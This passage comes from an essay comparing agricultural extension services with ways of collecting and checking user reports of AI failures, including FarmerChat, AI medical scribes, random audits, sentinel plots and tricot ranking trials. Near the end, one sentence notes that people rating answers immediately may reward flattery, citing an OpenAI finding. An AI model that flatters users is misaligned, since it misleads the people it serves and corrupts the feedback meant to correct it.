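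Giving farmers the power to hire advisers did not guarantee a better service either. In 2001 Uganda set up a system in which farmers' forums chose what they wanted help with, and took part in recruiting and supervising private advisers. Mangheni describes contracts of three to six months, later extended to a year. An adviser on one of the shorter contracts could be gone before the farmer knew whether the advice had worked. Farmers' groups were reluctant to pay even their 3 per cent share of the project budget, and politicians turned the programme into a way of handing out seed and other supplies. Uganda ended the programme in 2014.

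*Fostering demand-oriented service delivery?*, a study of a project in Benin, concludes that a service's response to farmers' demands depends less on who formally pays and who delivers than on how well farmers and advisers work out what farmers need. That seems right for advice to individual farmers. It applies less well to pooled observations, because someone still has to fund the laboratory, however well one farmer and one adviser understand each other.

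### Farmer levies and paid brokers

A levy is a charge that all the farmers in a sector pay, usually on what they sell. For the leaf disease, $20 from each of the 300 farms would cover the $6,000. According to Weltagrarbericht's *Changes in the Organization and Institutions of AKST*, part of an international assessment of agricultural research, farmers in North America and Europe lost influence over public research in the late twentieth century while large companies gained it. Levy boards remained one way for farmers to affect what researchers studied. New Zealand's levy-funded industry bodies also employ their own advisers, so farmers there did not depend entirely on private consultants.

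Dutch farmers paid levies that funded research contracts, and some advocates of participation regarded this kind of funding as the greatest influence users could have. But Klerkx and Leeuwis (2008), in *Institutionalizing end-user demand steering in agricultural R&D*, found that when farmers raised a problem, other people in the planning process changed the question until it no longer properly reflected what farmers needed.

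In *Matching demand and supply in the Dutch agricultural knowledge infrastructure*, Klerkx (2008) explains that researchers and coordinators thought farmers' requests were too unclear to plan from, so they rewrote them without involving the farmers. They also had little contact with the farmers once the work began. The levy gave farmers control of the money at the start, but no chance to say later that researchers had misunderstood their requests. The potato researchers in Peru had no levy, but they went back to farmers after every failed design.

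A second arrangement relies on brokers, who help farmers describe a problem and find someone who can solve it. *Matching demand and supply in the agricultural knowledge infrastructure* (Klerkx and Leeuwis, 2008) argues that the state should fund this work. One Dutch broker, the Dairy Farming Academy, got most of its money from the agriculture ministry and a levy-funded dairy board, and a little from users. It connected farmers who had the same question, much as the study groups had done. Klerkx found that starting from farmers' own questions could keep such a broker from looking like the government's messenger, although some existing advisers might see it as disruptive.

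Brokers are hard to keep going because the value of an introduction is difficult to show, before or after it happens. Farmers are therefore unwilling to pay the full cost, and public funders lose patience. InnoFac, a commercial broker, had the further problem that the research and consulting firms it was supposed to connect with clients thought they already did this work themselves. Klerkx concluded that some of a broker's tasks need public money to keep the broker impartial.

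Vouchers increased farmers' influence much less. The Dutch government gave farmers vouchers for advice on reducing nutrient pollution, hoping they would shop around. Advisers told their existing clients to spend the vouchers with them, and farmers often stuck with the adviser they had. Farmers' dispute with the government over the pollution rules, and their uncertainty about what the final rules would be, were bigger obstacles to reducing pollution than lack of knowledge. Farmers could use a voucher to buy advice on manure, but not to get their objections to the rules back to the government.

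### Competing AI companies

A hospital that pays for an AI medical scribe can threaten to cancel, which is the power that supporters of extension fees wanted farmers to have. If the hospital is large enough, the developer may place engineers on its premises. Experience with extension suggests that developers will deal fairly well with problems that matter a lot to one big customer.

Problems that affect many customers slightly are less likely to be investigated. If an error wastes an hour a month at each of 300 small clinics, none of them will pay to have it investigated. Developers have an advantage over farm consultants here because they can cheaply pool reports from all their own customers, so more feedback is probably lost between companies than within them. A developer that traces a fault to a widely used source of training data would help its rivals by telling them, and developers already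 share few of the reports they receive. Customers may also keep quiet. A law firm that has found a reliable way around a chatbot's errors has a reason to keep it from competitors, just as a tomato grower with a good crop has a reason to keep its methods private.

Hospitals could copy the levy by adding a small charge to each AI licence and using the money to pay investigators who work for all the hospitals. The Dutch experience suggests that the nurses who reported a problem should approve the investigators' version of the question before work starts and see the results before it ends. The contract would also have to require the results to be published.

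Researchers could test the prediction about rival companies by finding faults that affected several developers' products and establishing when and how each developer learned of them. If the later developers usually found out from their own users, months after the first, competition is probably keeping companies from sharing information. If they found out within days, through published research or staff who know each other, the comparison with privatized extension is misleading on this point.

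The effect of charging for contact is easier to study. A developer could give a random selection of small clinics a named person to call for free, and compare them with clinics that have only the usual support. The comparison should count distinct, confirmed faults that nobody had reported before, rather than calls, because clinics will call more when calling is free. Anyone planning to change how customers report failures should also start counting reports a year before the change. New Zealand did not do this before 1985, and researchers cannot collect those figures now.

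## What do extension agents add, and who could do their job for AI?

A small clinic with a named person to call would have something like an extension agent. The clinic could complain straight to the developer, just as a farmer could write to a research station. But a good agent does a lot of work on an observation before passing it on, and that work usually isn't done when someone sends a letter or a form.

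Suppose a farmer says her beans are dying. The agent asks which plants and leaves are affected, when the damage started, and what she did to the field beforehand. The agent then considers ordinary explanations, such as waterlogged soil or weedkiller drifting over from a neighbour. If none fits, the agent has to turn "they look burnt" into a description a plant pathologist can use, one that includes the variety, the age of the plants and the pattern of damage. The agent may also remember seeing the same damage on three nearby farms. The pathologist has never met the farmer but knows the agent, who can vouch for her as a careful observer. When an answer comes, the agent takes it back to her.

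Extension agents do six tasks: they draw out what happened, rule out other causes, translate the report for specialists, recognise repeated problems, vouch for the person reporting and bring back an answer.

*Grounding AI in practice*, by Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju, describes how agents do the first of these. In March 2025 the three held focus groups for the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) with about 30 extension officers from seven African countries, who were in Malawi for a conference. The officers typically greet farmers and make small talk, and they may drink tea, pray or dance with them at meetings. They question, listen and adjust their reasoning as they go, which helps when a farmer's first description is vague or leaves out the real worry. They speak more formally to older people and leaders, and may dress differently for them.

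The small talk probably also helps the agent rule out other causes. A farmer who put the fertiliser on late has to admit it before the agent can consider it as a cause, and most people would sooner admit a mistake to someone they know.

IFPRI held these discussions to improve AI tools that advise farmers, so the discussions covered how officers talk with farmers, not what they tell researchers. Officers sent to an international conference may also be better than average at their jobs.

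Software can already do parts of the agent's work. FLARE-AI puts a report into a standard format, and Clio groups similar conversations. Vouching for a report is harder to automate because it depends on having a reputation to lose. If an agent forwards ten false alarms, specialists will stop returning that agent's calls, so a call from an agent they still listen to is some evidence that the problem is real.

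### Five thousand farmers to one agent

Few farmers get this treatment. Davis and colleagues give the recommended ratio as about one agent to 500 farmers, but in many countries the actual ratio is more like one to 5,000. An agent who visits ten farms a day on 200 days a year makes 2,000 visits, enough to see each of 500 farmers four times a year. Each of 5,000 farmers would get one visit every two and a half years, long after a sick crop has died. At an IFPRI workshop in Liberia, a participant put the ratio there at more than 40,000 farmers to one agent, which would mean more than 20 years between visits.

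Agents also have other duties, such as paperwork for loans, and their preference for larger farms leaves even fewer visits for small ones.

Agrochemical companies also give advice, and Davis and colleagues warn that farmers risk exploitation when advice depends on selling them products. An adviser who earns commission on a pesticide has a reason to blame the farmer's spraying when told that the pesticide has stopped working. The adviser may still tell the manufacturer, which could fix the product, but will probably be slower to tell a public researcher or the next customer.

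### A bag of seeds and a GPS phone

Better incentives might make agents more useful, and two large experiments tested this. In Malawi, each government agent was responsible for an average of 2,450 households and about half the posts were vacant, so the agents needed farmers to help spread advice. BenYishay and Mobarak (2014), in *Social Learning and Communication*, randomly assigned 168 villages to different messengers. In some villages the agent taught a new farming method directly. In others the agent trained either one lead farmer, who was educated and had more land, or five "peer farmers", whom the village nominated as ordinary. In a random subset of villages, the messengers could earn a small reward, such as a bag of seeds, for doing well. The methods were pit planting, which Ragasa later studied, and a kind of composting, according to IPA's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in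 Malawi*, a summary by the organisation that ran the fieldwork.

Without a reward, the peer farmers didn't bother to learn the method themselves, let alone teach it. With a reward, they persuaded more of their neighbours to adopt it than anyone else did. This held in villages with the same number of messengers per head, which suggests that the peer farmers didn't do better simply because there were five of them to one lead farmer. Lead farmers had more social connections and were better regarded by their neighbours, but farmers were most convinced by people whose land and supplies resembled their own. BenYishay's *Can social networks lead to more cost-effective aid?* puts the cost at roughly $17 per family and the average gain in maize at $77.

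The experiment in Paraguay used monitoring instead of rewards. In 2014 the government gave some agents phones with GPS so that supervisors could see where they were and how long they stayed. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021) asked each supervisor which agents should get a phone, then handed the phones out at random (*Information Technology and Government Decentralization*). The phones raised the share of farmers visited in the previous week by 6 percentage points, or 22 per cent, although agents got no extra pay for more visits. The study found no sign that visits became shorter, and farmers were slightly more satisfied.

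The whole improvement came from agents whom the supervisors would have picked. The share of farmers visited rose by 15.4 points among these agents and fell by a statistically insignificant 3.6 points among the others. Dal Bó and colleagues had data on the agents' sex, cognitive ability and personality, but these explained the supervisors' choices poorly, so the supervisors evidently knew something about their staff that the data didn't capture.

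Neither experiment measured whether farmers' problems reached researchers. The Malawi trial tracked advice going down to farmers. In Paraguay, agents could use the phones to photograph a diseased crop and get advice from a specialist. That is the kind of upward report that matters here, but the main results concern visits and satisfaction. Paraguay's agents also had only about 80 farmers each, while an agent with 5,000 may already be making as many visits as the fuel allows.

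Rewarding agents for reporting problems upward would be harder than rewarding them for spreading a known method, because an evaluator can see in the field whether a farmer has dug the pits. Paying for every report would attract many trivial ones, while paying only for confirmed problems could mean waiting years, as with the deformed ears of corn. A ministry could instead pay a random half of its agents for each problem that a specialist judges new and worth investigating, then compare how many such problems each half found.

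If the findings of both trials apply to hospitals, a nurse asked to collect AI failures on top of a full shift, for no reward, may do very little, as the unrewarded peer farmers did, and ward managers can probably name the colleagues who would do it well. It would be worth asking the managers before sending everyone a call for volunteers.

### Farmer.Chat

AI now does part of some agents' advisory work. In 2023 Digital Green, a non-profit that had spent years making videos with farmers, began work on FarmerChat (originally written Farmer.Chat), a chatbot that answers farming questions sent as text, voice notes or photos. It looks up relevant passages in a collection of farming material, and a language model uses them to write an answer. FarmerChat also has failures of its own that somebody has to notice and report.

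Agents were among the app's first users. Sharma's *How an AI-Based App Is Bridging the Information Gap for India's Farmers* describes an initial rollout through more than 5,000 government agents in five Indian states. OpenAI, whose models the app uses, counted over 4,500 agents using it in India and Kenya by January 2024. Agents use it to look up answers for farmers and to learn, and they introduce farmers to it. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) found that Kenyan agents often got questions beyond their expertise, and that farmers then had to wait for an answer. One lead farmer said agents didn't always pick up the phone.

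The chatbot is very good at detecting repeated questions. It answered about 75 per cent of questions in 2024, and two-thirds of its failures to answer were due to information missing from its collection. Those failures gave Digital Green a list of what else farmers wanted to know, which the regional research centres in Kenya once had to run their own surveys to find out. Digital Green could also see a surge in questions about pests and diseases in March and April 2024 without waiting for a monthly workshop. Users also liked being able to ask the chatbot many questions, which they had hesitated to do with a human adviser.

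The chatbot was much worse at getting farmers to explain what had happened. Singh and colleagues quote one question that reads just "Coffee spraying". An extension officer would ask what the farmer had sprayed, when, and what was wrong with the coffee. In February 2024 Digital Green added follow-up questions that the farmer could tap, and these came to account for over 45 per cent of interactions at peak times. But these are questions for the farmer to ask the chatbot, so the farmer can learn more about coffee from them while Digital Green learns nothing new about the farmer's field.

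High, Singh and Nemes (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension*, conclude that Digital Green's tool "still leans towards individualised, one-way communication". This admission is fairly damaging because Namita Singh also led Digital Green's 2024 paper on the tool. Farmers could rate answers with a thumb or stars and add a comment, but few did. Digital Green has relied more on studying farmers' questions, which it has used to help agriculture departments decide which advice to develop. These questions show what farmers wanted to know, but not whether the advice worked.

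The individual format has another drawback. IFPRI's *Asking the right questions* points out that farmers have long learned collectively, by watching and arguing with each other. If six farmers separately ask a chatbot about the same yellow leaves, only Digital Green can see the pattern, and each farmer may keep suspecting that the mistake was their own.

Someone has to go back to the farmer to find out whether the advice worked, and a survey can do part of this. 60 Decibels' *Lean Data Insights For Digital Green* (2025) surveyed 450 randomly chosen users in Kenya by phone. Digital Green had supplied the last three questions from each of 7,131 users, with the chatbot's answers, so the survey could link what farmers said to the advice they had received. But all the respondents had used the tool at least once, and only 28 per cent were women.

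According to Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users*, Digital Green also has local agronomists and vets regularly review the answers given to farmers and feed corrections back into the models. These reviewers do the job of a subject-matter specialist. They can catch a wrong dose, but if a farmer has described the wrong disease, the answer may look correct.

FarmerChat may also acquire the commission seller's conflict of interest. On its product page, *FarmerChat*, Digital Green offers agribusinesses the chance to embed referrals to dealers and to "shape the AI knowledge base to reflect your offerings and objectives". In *Cultivating the Future* (2026), it planned to let the app compare local fertiliser prices and arrange the purchase. A farmer might find the referrals and the purchasing service useful. But if a sponsor's product fails, the sponsor may have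 some influence over what the chatbot tells the next farmer about it.

Published figures for FarmerChat's size vary widely. Davis and colleagues give 165,000 farmers and over 200 million queries in the year to March 2025, or about 1,200 queries per farmer. That is almost certainly a mistake, since Devex's *AI for agriculture*, based on a February 2026 talk by Digital Green's technology chief, puts the total at over 10 million. Digital Green's product page gives two totals, "over 5 million" and "6.2M+". The 2024 paper reports over 300,000 queries, but its figures by country add up to about 275,500.

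User numbers are no clearer. Digital Green announced over a million users in five countries in February 2026, but the head of its Indian branch told Sharma that the million were installs. Rural Voice reports a million users in India alone, with just over 3 million queries, or about three each. Ten million queries is probably the best current figure, and it is more useful than the number of installs to anyone interested in feedback.

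### One sleep specialist and 467 comments

In hospitals, doctors' comments on AI scribes are a closer equivalent of the farmer's report. Doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) who used a scribe called Abridge could comment on each note it drafted. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed these comments from June 2024 to October 2025.

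In that time, 470 physicians used Abridge in 50,123 consultations and commented on 467 of them, less than 1%. Most of the physicians (415) never commented, while one submitted 151 comments.

The researchers used software to sort the comments into clusters by meaning. They removed 77 that had nothing to do with safety, such as requests for new features, and sorted the remaining 390 again. The largest cluster, with 72 comments, was about medication. Abridge had misspelled the names of drugs, recorded wrong doses and given vague instructions for changing a dose gradually. Other comments described diagnoses that the patient didn't have, or a relative's history recorded as the patient's own.

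The second-largest cluster, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine. Abridge left out details of sleep disorders and the phone numbers of sleep centres. Most of the comments appear to come from one prolific sleep specialist, but a smaller sleep cluster remained when Dai and colleagues limited every physician to ten comments. The scribe may be worse at sleep medicine than at other specialties, or it may be equally bad at all of them and the sleep specialist may report its failures more diligently than other physicians do.

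An extension agent could have made good progress on this in an afternoon by visiting the specialist and then asking two colleagues in the same field to check their last 20 notes. Many other comments also needed a visit, including 14 fragments such as "Hi" and "could not use" and 15 that consisted of the word "comprehensive". In the first round of sorting, the software set aside 148 comments as noise, although they clearly contained safety problems.

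UCSF also sent an open-ended survey to doctors who used any AI scribe, and analysed responses from 279 of them. Only 50 of those doctors used Abridge, about as many as had commented inside the app. The survey's most useful finding was that doctors using different companies' scribes had very similar complaints, which no vendor could have learned from its own customers.

Dai and colleagues stress that doctors who report nothing may still have concerns, because many will correct the note and move on. The hospital could find some of these unreported errors by comparing each draft with the version the doctor signed, but somebody would still have to separate corrections of wrong doses from changes of style. Dai and colleagues also don't say whether Abridge or UCSF fixed anything in response to the comments, so we can't tell from their study what the reporting achieved.

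### What happened to 107 comments on Hyperscribe

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) follows clinicians' comments further, through to their outcomes. Canvas Medical makes patient-record software and Hyperscribe, an AI scribe that works inside it. Between September and December 2025, clinicians at practices using Hyperscribe left 107 comments. The company linked each comment to a record of how it was investigated and sorted the outcomes into six kinds, from an engineering fix to "customer education", which meant that the system had worked as designed but the clinician had expected something else.

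One clinician complained that a note was nearly perfect, except that it recorded the father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. Hyperscribe turns audio into a transcript, the transcript into instructions, and the instructions into entries in the patient's record, and it logs each stage. The logs let engineers trace the fault to the stage that reads the transcript, where the model's instructions about who was speaking were vague. Within one release of the complaint, they rewrote those instructions to distinguish patient, clinician and family, and switched to a speech-recognition service that was better at telling voices apart. Complaints of this kind then fell to two.

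The overall record is patchier, with published outcomes for only 19 of the 107 comments. Six were fixes, seven customer education, four requests for customised settings and two requests for new features. Another 26 comments were praise that needed no investigation, which leaves about 60 with no published outcome. The company also had a category for complex faults that needed longer research, and its example is one patient's data contaminating another's for unclear reasons. That sounds like the most dangerous problem in the study, but the tally lists no outcomes in that category.

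The vendor was judging its own product, which matters most in the customer education cases. Five of those seven cases concerned notes that were too wordy or too compressed. The clinicians may have misunderstood the product, but if five farmers misread the same instruction on a seed bag, a good extension agent would tell the company to rewrite it. To its credit, Canvas let users give examples of the level of detail they wanted.

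Errors made up 79 per cent of comments in September and 30 per cent in December, while praise rose from 14 to 45 per cent. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that acting on feedback worked. The samples may have been tiny, since those percentages would fit as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. Canvas's tests suggest another cause. The company scored seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 cases, using criteria written by clinicians. The first four versions, which included changes to instructions and data structure, all had median scores of about 84 per cent. The score jumped to about 95 per cent when Canvas moved to newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so those models may partly explain why clinicians were happier.

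Still, the comments revealed faults that tests scoring the quality of finished notes could not. For example, users found that they couldn't stop a paused recording without first resuming it, and the team redesigned the controls.

### Who could be the agent?

An intermediary is a person or body that collects, checks and passes on reports between users and developers. The AI industry has several candidates for this role, and each lacks something a good extension agent has.

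| Candidate | Access to users and evidence | Independence | Power to get a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's safety team | Good: staff, records and several vendors' products | From the vendor, but not from its own managers | Can restrict or drop a product, but not repair it |
| Vendor's engineers | Excellent, but only for their own product | Low | High |
| Union or professional body | Good among members, poor for logs | High, though with its own interests | Moderate, through bargaining or reputation |
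| Incident database | Poor | High | Low |
| Public AI extension service | Good wherever it visits | High if its funding is secure | Low unless law or contracts provide it |

A hospital's safety team is best placed to rule out other causes. It can read the patient's record, talk to the doctor and check whether a second vendor's scribe makes the same mistake. But the hospital's managers chose the product and may not welcome evidence that they chose badly. Most small clinics don't have such a team.

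Vendors' engineers are best placed to trace a fault and repair it. Some software companies place engineers, often called "forward-deployed engineers", with large customers to adapt the product to the customer's work. An engineer who sits beside nurses for a month will see many failures that the nurses would never have reported, and can try a change the same day and watch what happens. But the company will send engineers where contracts are large. It may also judge them by how much more the customer buys, which would give them the same reason as a seller on commission to blame failures on users' lack of training instead of on the product.

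A union could help vouch for people who report failures. A nurse can report through a union representative who knows her and also hears from other hospitals that use the same product. But a representative usually can't see the software's logs, and a vendor will discount reports from a union that is campaigning against AI for other reasons, such as jobs. Professional bodies have less at stake in staffing disputes, and they know the subject. A society of sleep specialists could ask its members whether their AI scribes leave out the same details that UCSF's diligent critic noticed, and find out in a week or two whether the problem is general.

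Incident databases are independent and permanent, but they rely mostly on the press. A database could become a better intermediary by employing a few people to phone those who report failures and ask the questions an extension officer would ask. It would need money for salaries, and hospitals would have to let their staff talk to it.

A public AI extension service would follow the farming model most closely. State universities might employ agents to visit small clinics, schools and local councils, which are unlikely to have a safety team or a vendor's engineer. The agents would need to offer useful advice about AI, because few clinics would make time for someone who only wanted to collect complaints. Like farm agents, they could notice problems while helping people. For example, an agent showing a doctor how to set up an AI scribe might spot errors in its notes.

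The cost depends mainly on the caseload. Suppose a state wants to visit each of its 1,000 small practices twice a year. An agent who makes four thorough visits a week for 45 weeks makes 180 a year, so the state needs about 11 agents. At $150,000 each per year, including travel and overheads, they would cost about $1,650 per practice per year. That could be cheap if the agents find a few serious faults that also affect thousands of other practices, but poor value if they mostly reset passwords. Nobody could know without trying it, and a state could start with two agents and a random sample of practices.

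Such a service would still need specialists behind it. An agent who visits a clinic on Monday and a school on Tuesday can't be an expert in both drug doses and marking, and the products would change between visits. The service would also have no authority over developers, just as extension agents had none over plant breeders. Developers could agree to investigate a certain number of its reports each year, or a government could put the service inside a regulator, which would give its reports more force. But Dutch farm advisers had trouble looking after farmers while enforcing pollution rules, and a clinic that fears an inspection may tell the agent that everything is fine.

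## How can scattered reports become reliable evidence?

An agent who visits clinics will hear much more from some than from others, and the clinics that complain most may not have the worst software. Suppose two groups of clinics each use an AI scribe in 10,000 consultations. For simplicity, assume that staff notice every failure and differ only in their willingness to report.

| | Group A | Group B |
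|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Failures | 100 | 50 |
| Reporting rate | 5% | 20% |
| Reports | 5 | 10 |

The software fails twice as often in group A as in group B, but group B sends in twice as many reports. A developer that sends its engineers wherever complaints are most frequent will send them to group B, where the software fails less often.

The number of reports equals sessions × failure rate × reporting rate, where the reporting rate is the share of noticed failures that someone reports. Without knowing the reporting rate, nobody can work out the failure rate from the number of reports, and collecting more reports doesn't help. With a million sessions in each group, the totals would be 500 and 1,000, and comparing them would be just as misleading, even though the larger numbers would look more convincing.

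Reporting rates vary a good deal. At UCSF, one doctor wrote roughly a third of the comments on the Abridge scribe, while most wrote none. Dai and colleagues' paper on aggregated individual reporting cites studies of existing reporting systems in which different groups often reported different kinds of problems at different rates.

One response is to assume a limit on how much reporting rates can differ. If clinics in either group are at most four times as likely to report a failure as those in the other, and group B files ten reports to group A's five, then group B's failure rate could be anywhere from half to eight times group A's. Even ignoring chance, group B would need more than four times as many reports as group A to show that its software was worse. This method detects only large differences, and somebody still has to justify the limit.

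### What a random audit costs

The alternative is to stop relying on people to come forward. An auditor picks sessions at random from each group and checks every one. The number needed per group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

where p and q are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so that if the groups were really the same, the auditor would wrongly announce a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With failure rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, n comes to about 4,700. The auditor would expect to find about 47 failures in group A and 23 or 24 in group B.

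That makes 9,400 sessions in all. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 780 hours, or nearly five months of one person's full-time work. Comparing common failures takes far fewer sessions. If the rates were 10 and 5 per cent, about 430 sessions per group would be enough.

The auditor has to select sessions at random from all of them. If doctors choose which notes to hand over, the audit has the same bias as the reports. An audit also makes the reports more useful, because it can be used to estimate the reporting rate. If the auditor estimates that group A had about 100 failures, and its staff reported five, then they report about one failure in 20. The developer can use that rate to interpret later reports until something that affects reporting changes, such as the position of the button.

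### Inspecting healthy fields

Soybean rust, a fungal disease that can destroy a field within a few weeks, first appeared in the continental United States in November 2004. Waiting for farmers to report it would have been risky because few American growers had ever seen it, several other diseases look similar, and the wind can carry its spores hundreds of miles in a day. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), soybean growers' organisations and the states prepared for the 2005 season with more than 1,000 sentinel plots, according to *Agriculture Production* (2006), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

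A sentinel plot is a small patch of soybeans, or another plant that catches soybean rust, that somebody inspects on a schedule whether or not anyone suspects a problem. A typical plot covered about 2,500 square feet. States planted them a few weeks before the season began so that rust would show up there first. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *The Value of Plant Disease Early-Warning Systems*, inspectors visited at least every three days in high-risk areas and at least once a week elsewhere. Extension services did much of this work. *Estimating the Value of an Early-Warning System* (Roberts, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2009) describes extension agents checking both soybean plots and stands of kudzu, a wild vine that also carries rust.

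The inspectors recorded where they had found no rust as well as where they had found it. On USDA's public map, red counties had confirmed rust, while in green counties people had looked for it and found none. UW Extension (2016) reports that staff in Wisconsin checked 22 plots every week until the end of August. Rust never got beyond nine southern states that year, so all of Wisconsin's inspections were negative, but its farmers could rely on those results. A system that only collects complaints can't show where people looked for a problem and didn't find one.

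A clean inspection is more reassuring when it covers more cases. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen AI notes and finds no failures, the true failure rate is very probably below 1 per cent, because at that rate only about one in 20 samples of 300 would contain no failures. If 300 notes merely produce no complaints, the failure rate could be almost anything.

USDA and the states put the plots where farmers grew a lot of soybeans and where rust might survive the winter. That was sensible for an early warning, but because the plots were not a random sample of American soybeans, the share of infected plots was not an estimate of the share of infected farmland. The inspections were also less regular than planned. USDA asked every state for weekly results, but two states updated the website only four times all season, and another updated it 162 times. GAO warned that such gaps would weaken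 the models that forecast where rust would spread next.

### What was the warning worth?

The Economic Research Service valued the network by estimating how much a better forecast would improve farmers' decisions. A farmer has three options. Spraying in advance costs $25.63 an acre and limits the loss to about 1 per cent of the crop if rust arrives. Watching the field costs $6.71 an acre. If rust appears, the farmer spends another $13.81 an acre on a different spray and loses about 7 per cent of the crop. Doing nothing is free, but the farmer loses about a quarter of the crop if rust arrives.

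For a typical farm in the Corn Belt, the best choice was to do nothing if the chance of rust was below 19 per cent, to watch for rust if the chance was between 19 and 63 per cent, and to spray in advance if it was higher. A forecast is therefore worth most to a farmer near one of those two thresholds, because it is most likely to change what that farmer does, and worth nothing to a farmer who would do the same anyway.

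USDA estimated that its rust forecasts produced benefits of between $11 million and $299 million in 2005, depending mainly on whether they removed 20 or 80 per cent of farmers' uncertainty. The programme's reported cost was between $2.6 million and almost $5 million. USDA was using a model to assess its own programme, and the forecasts overstated the spread of rust that year. But the lowest benefit estimate, which assumes a fairly poor forecast, is still more than twice the highest cost estimate.

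Plant pathologists reviewing the 2006 season noted that several states had first found rust in a sentinel plot, according to NIMSS's *SAES-422 Multistate Research Activity Accomplishments Report*, one of a series on joint research by the states. But the network was hard to sustain after the initial alarm. A survey covering the years to 2012, also in the NIMSS series, found that the number of plots had fallen by more than half and funding had dropped substantially.

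A health authority could set up sentinel clinics in the same way. It might choose 30 clinics, including small ones that never complain, and pay a clinician to check ten random notes from each every week. If a new fault affected one note in 100, checking 300 notes a week would give a 95 per cent chance of catching it within a week. As with rust, the money would be well spent only if somebody acted on a warning, for example by making doctors double-check every dose until the developer fixed the fault.

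### Three varieties on every farm

Sentinel plots are good for detecting a known disease. Choosing between products is a different problem, because people have different standards and work in different conditions. For example, a farmer with good soil may be very happy with a mediocre bean variety.

Tricot, short for "triadic comparison of technology options", deals with this by having each farmer compare three varieties on the same farm. *The tricot approach* (de Sousa, van Etten and colleagues, 2024) traces the method partly to Rhoades and Booth's work on potato storage in Peru. Tricot was also a response to the faults of earlier group trials. In one of those trials, farmers visited the plots only a few times and judged the varieties mainly on a single field day, then often found that the varieties performed quite differently at home.

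A tricot trial might include 12 varieties. Software divides them into overlapping sets of three, and a field agent gives each farmer one set in packages that hide the names. The farmer grows all three and records which was best and which was worst for traits such as yield, taste and drought resistance. The farmers learn the names at the end.

Each farmer ranks the varieties instead of scoring them, so a farmer who complains about everything and one who never complains will give the same ranking if they agree on the order. Every participant is asked for a ranking, so the results don't depend on who feels strongly enough to get in touch. Farmers who drop out can still bias the results if they gave up because of a bad variety.

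Researchers usually combine the rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which gives each variety a positive number called its worth. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The farmer first picks a favourite from the three, with probabilities proportional to their worths, then picks between the remaining two by the same rule. If varieties A, B and C have worths a, b and c, the probability that a farmer ranks them in that order is

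P(A, then B, then C) = a/(a + b + c) × b/(b + c)

Suppose the worths are 3, 2 and 1. The probability of A coming first is 3/6, and the probability of B then beating C is 2/3, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 1/3. The other five orders follow in the same way:

| Ranking | Calculation | Probability | Expected number among 60 farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3/6 × 2/3 | 1/3 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 3/6 × 1/3 | 1/6 | 10 |
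| B, A, C | 2/6 × 3/4 | 1/4 | 15 |
| B, C, A | 2/6 × 1/4 | 1/12 | 5 |
| C, A, B | 1/6 × 3/5 | 1/10 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 × 2/5 | 1/15 | 4 |

Fifteen of the 60 farmers would rank C above A, although A's worth is three times as high. Someone who heard from only one of those 15 would be misled about the order, but the 60 rankings together make it fairly clear.

In a real trial, researchers start with the rankings and look for the worths that would make those rankings most probable. Only the ratios between the worths matter, so 6, 4 and 2 would give the same table. Because the sets overlap, researchers can compare varieties that never grew on the same farm. If some farmers compare A with C and others compare C with E, researchers can use C to compare A with E.

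### How accurate are the farmers?

One farmer's ranking is not very reliable. De Sousa and colleagues describe a comparison in Honduras in which farmers and breeders evaluated plots independently. The farmers' pooled rankings were adequately accurate, but it took many farmers to offset individual errors. Their rule of thumb is about 150 farms for 12 varieties, so that roughly 37 farmers judge each variety.

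*Estimating on-farm genotypic performance and variability using ranking data* (Dorado-Betancourt, van Eeuwijk and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer, more exact test, using four trials of groundnut, maize and sweet potato that had both farmers' rankings of yield and measured yields. The genetic differences estimated from rankings and from measurements had correlations of 0.96 to 0.997, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One of the four trials should count for little because its measured yields showed almost no genetic difference. In simulations, rankings needed about 30 per cent more farms than measurements for the same precision, and about 30 farms per variety were usually enough.

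With enough farms, researchers can also work out which variety suits which climate. They group the farms by weather, such as the longest run of dry days in the season, and estimate each variety's worth separately for each group. De Sousa and colleagues report that van Etten and others did this with 12,409 plots in Nicaragua, India and Ethiopia. The rankings reflected how climate affected each variety, and the researchers could use them to predict which varieties would do well in other places and seasons. In a later trial in Ghana, 1,268 farmers tested 17 kinds of sweet potato. A newly released one called SARI-Janlow stood out where the season had long dry spells and very hot days, which an ordinary average would not have shown.

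In Rwanda, tricot also cost 27 per cent less than a conventional trial for the same amount of statistical information. The individual format helped women and younger farmers, who might have kept quiet in a group rather than contradict senior men. But de Sousa, van Etten and many of their co-authors developed or use the method themselves. They also found that better evidence about the varieties on offer did little to increase adoption. Three years after trials in Central America, about 20 per cent of tricot farmers were growing a variety from the trial, compared with 18 per cent of farmers who had taken part in older group trials.

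Plant breeders also objected that rankings are relative, so a farmer with three bad varieties still has to put one first. This objection matters a great deal for AI. The remedy is to measure yields on some of the farms as well.

A hospital could run a tricot trial of AI scribes by showing each doctor three unlabelled drafts of the same consultation. Doctors who never file complaints would take part on the same terms as those who often do. The hospital would also have to check a sample of the winning drafts for errors, since the best of three could still be dangerous. It would need to consider when doctors rank the drafts, because farmers rank yield after the harvest, whereas people who rate an answer as soon as they read it may prefer flattery, as OpenAI found in April 2025. *gosset*, which describes software for analysing tricot trials, includes an example from Nicaragua in which farmers'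 overall rankings of beans followed yield most closely, then taste and how well the beans would sell. A similar analysis could show whether doctors favour accurate notes or merely well-written ones.

### Sick plants at the laboratory

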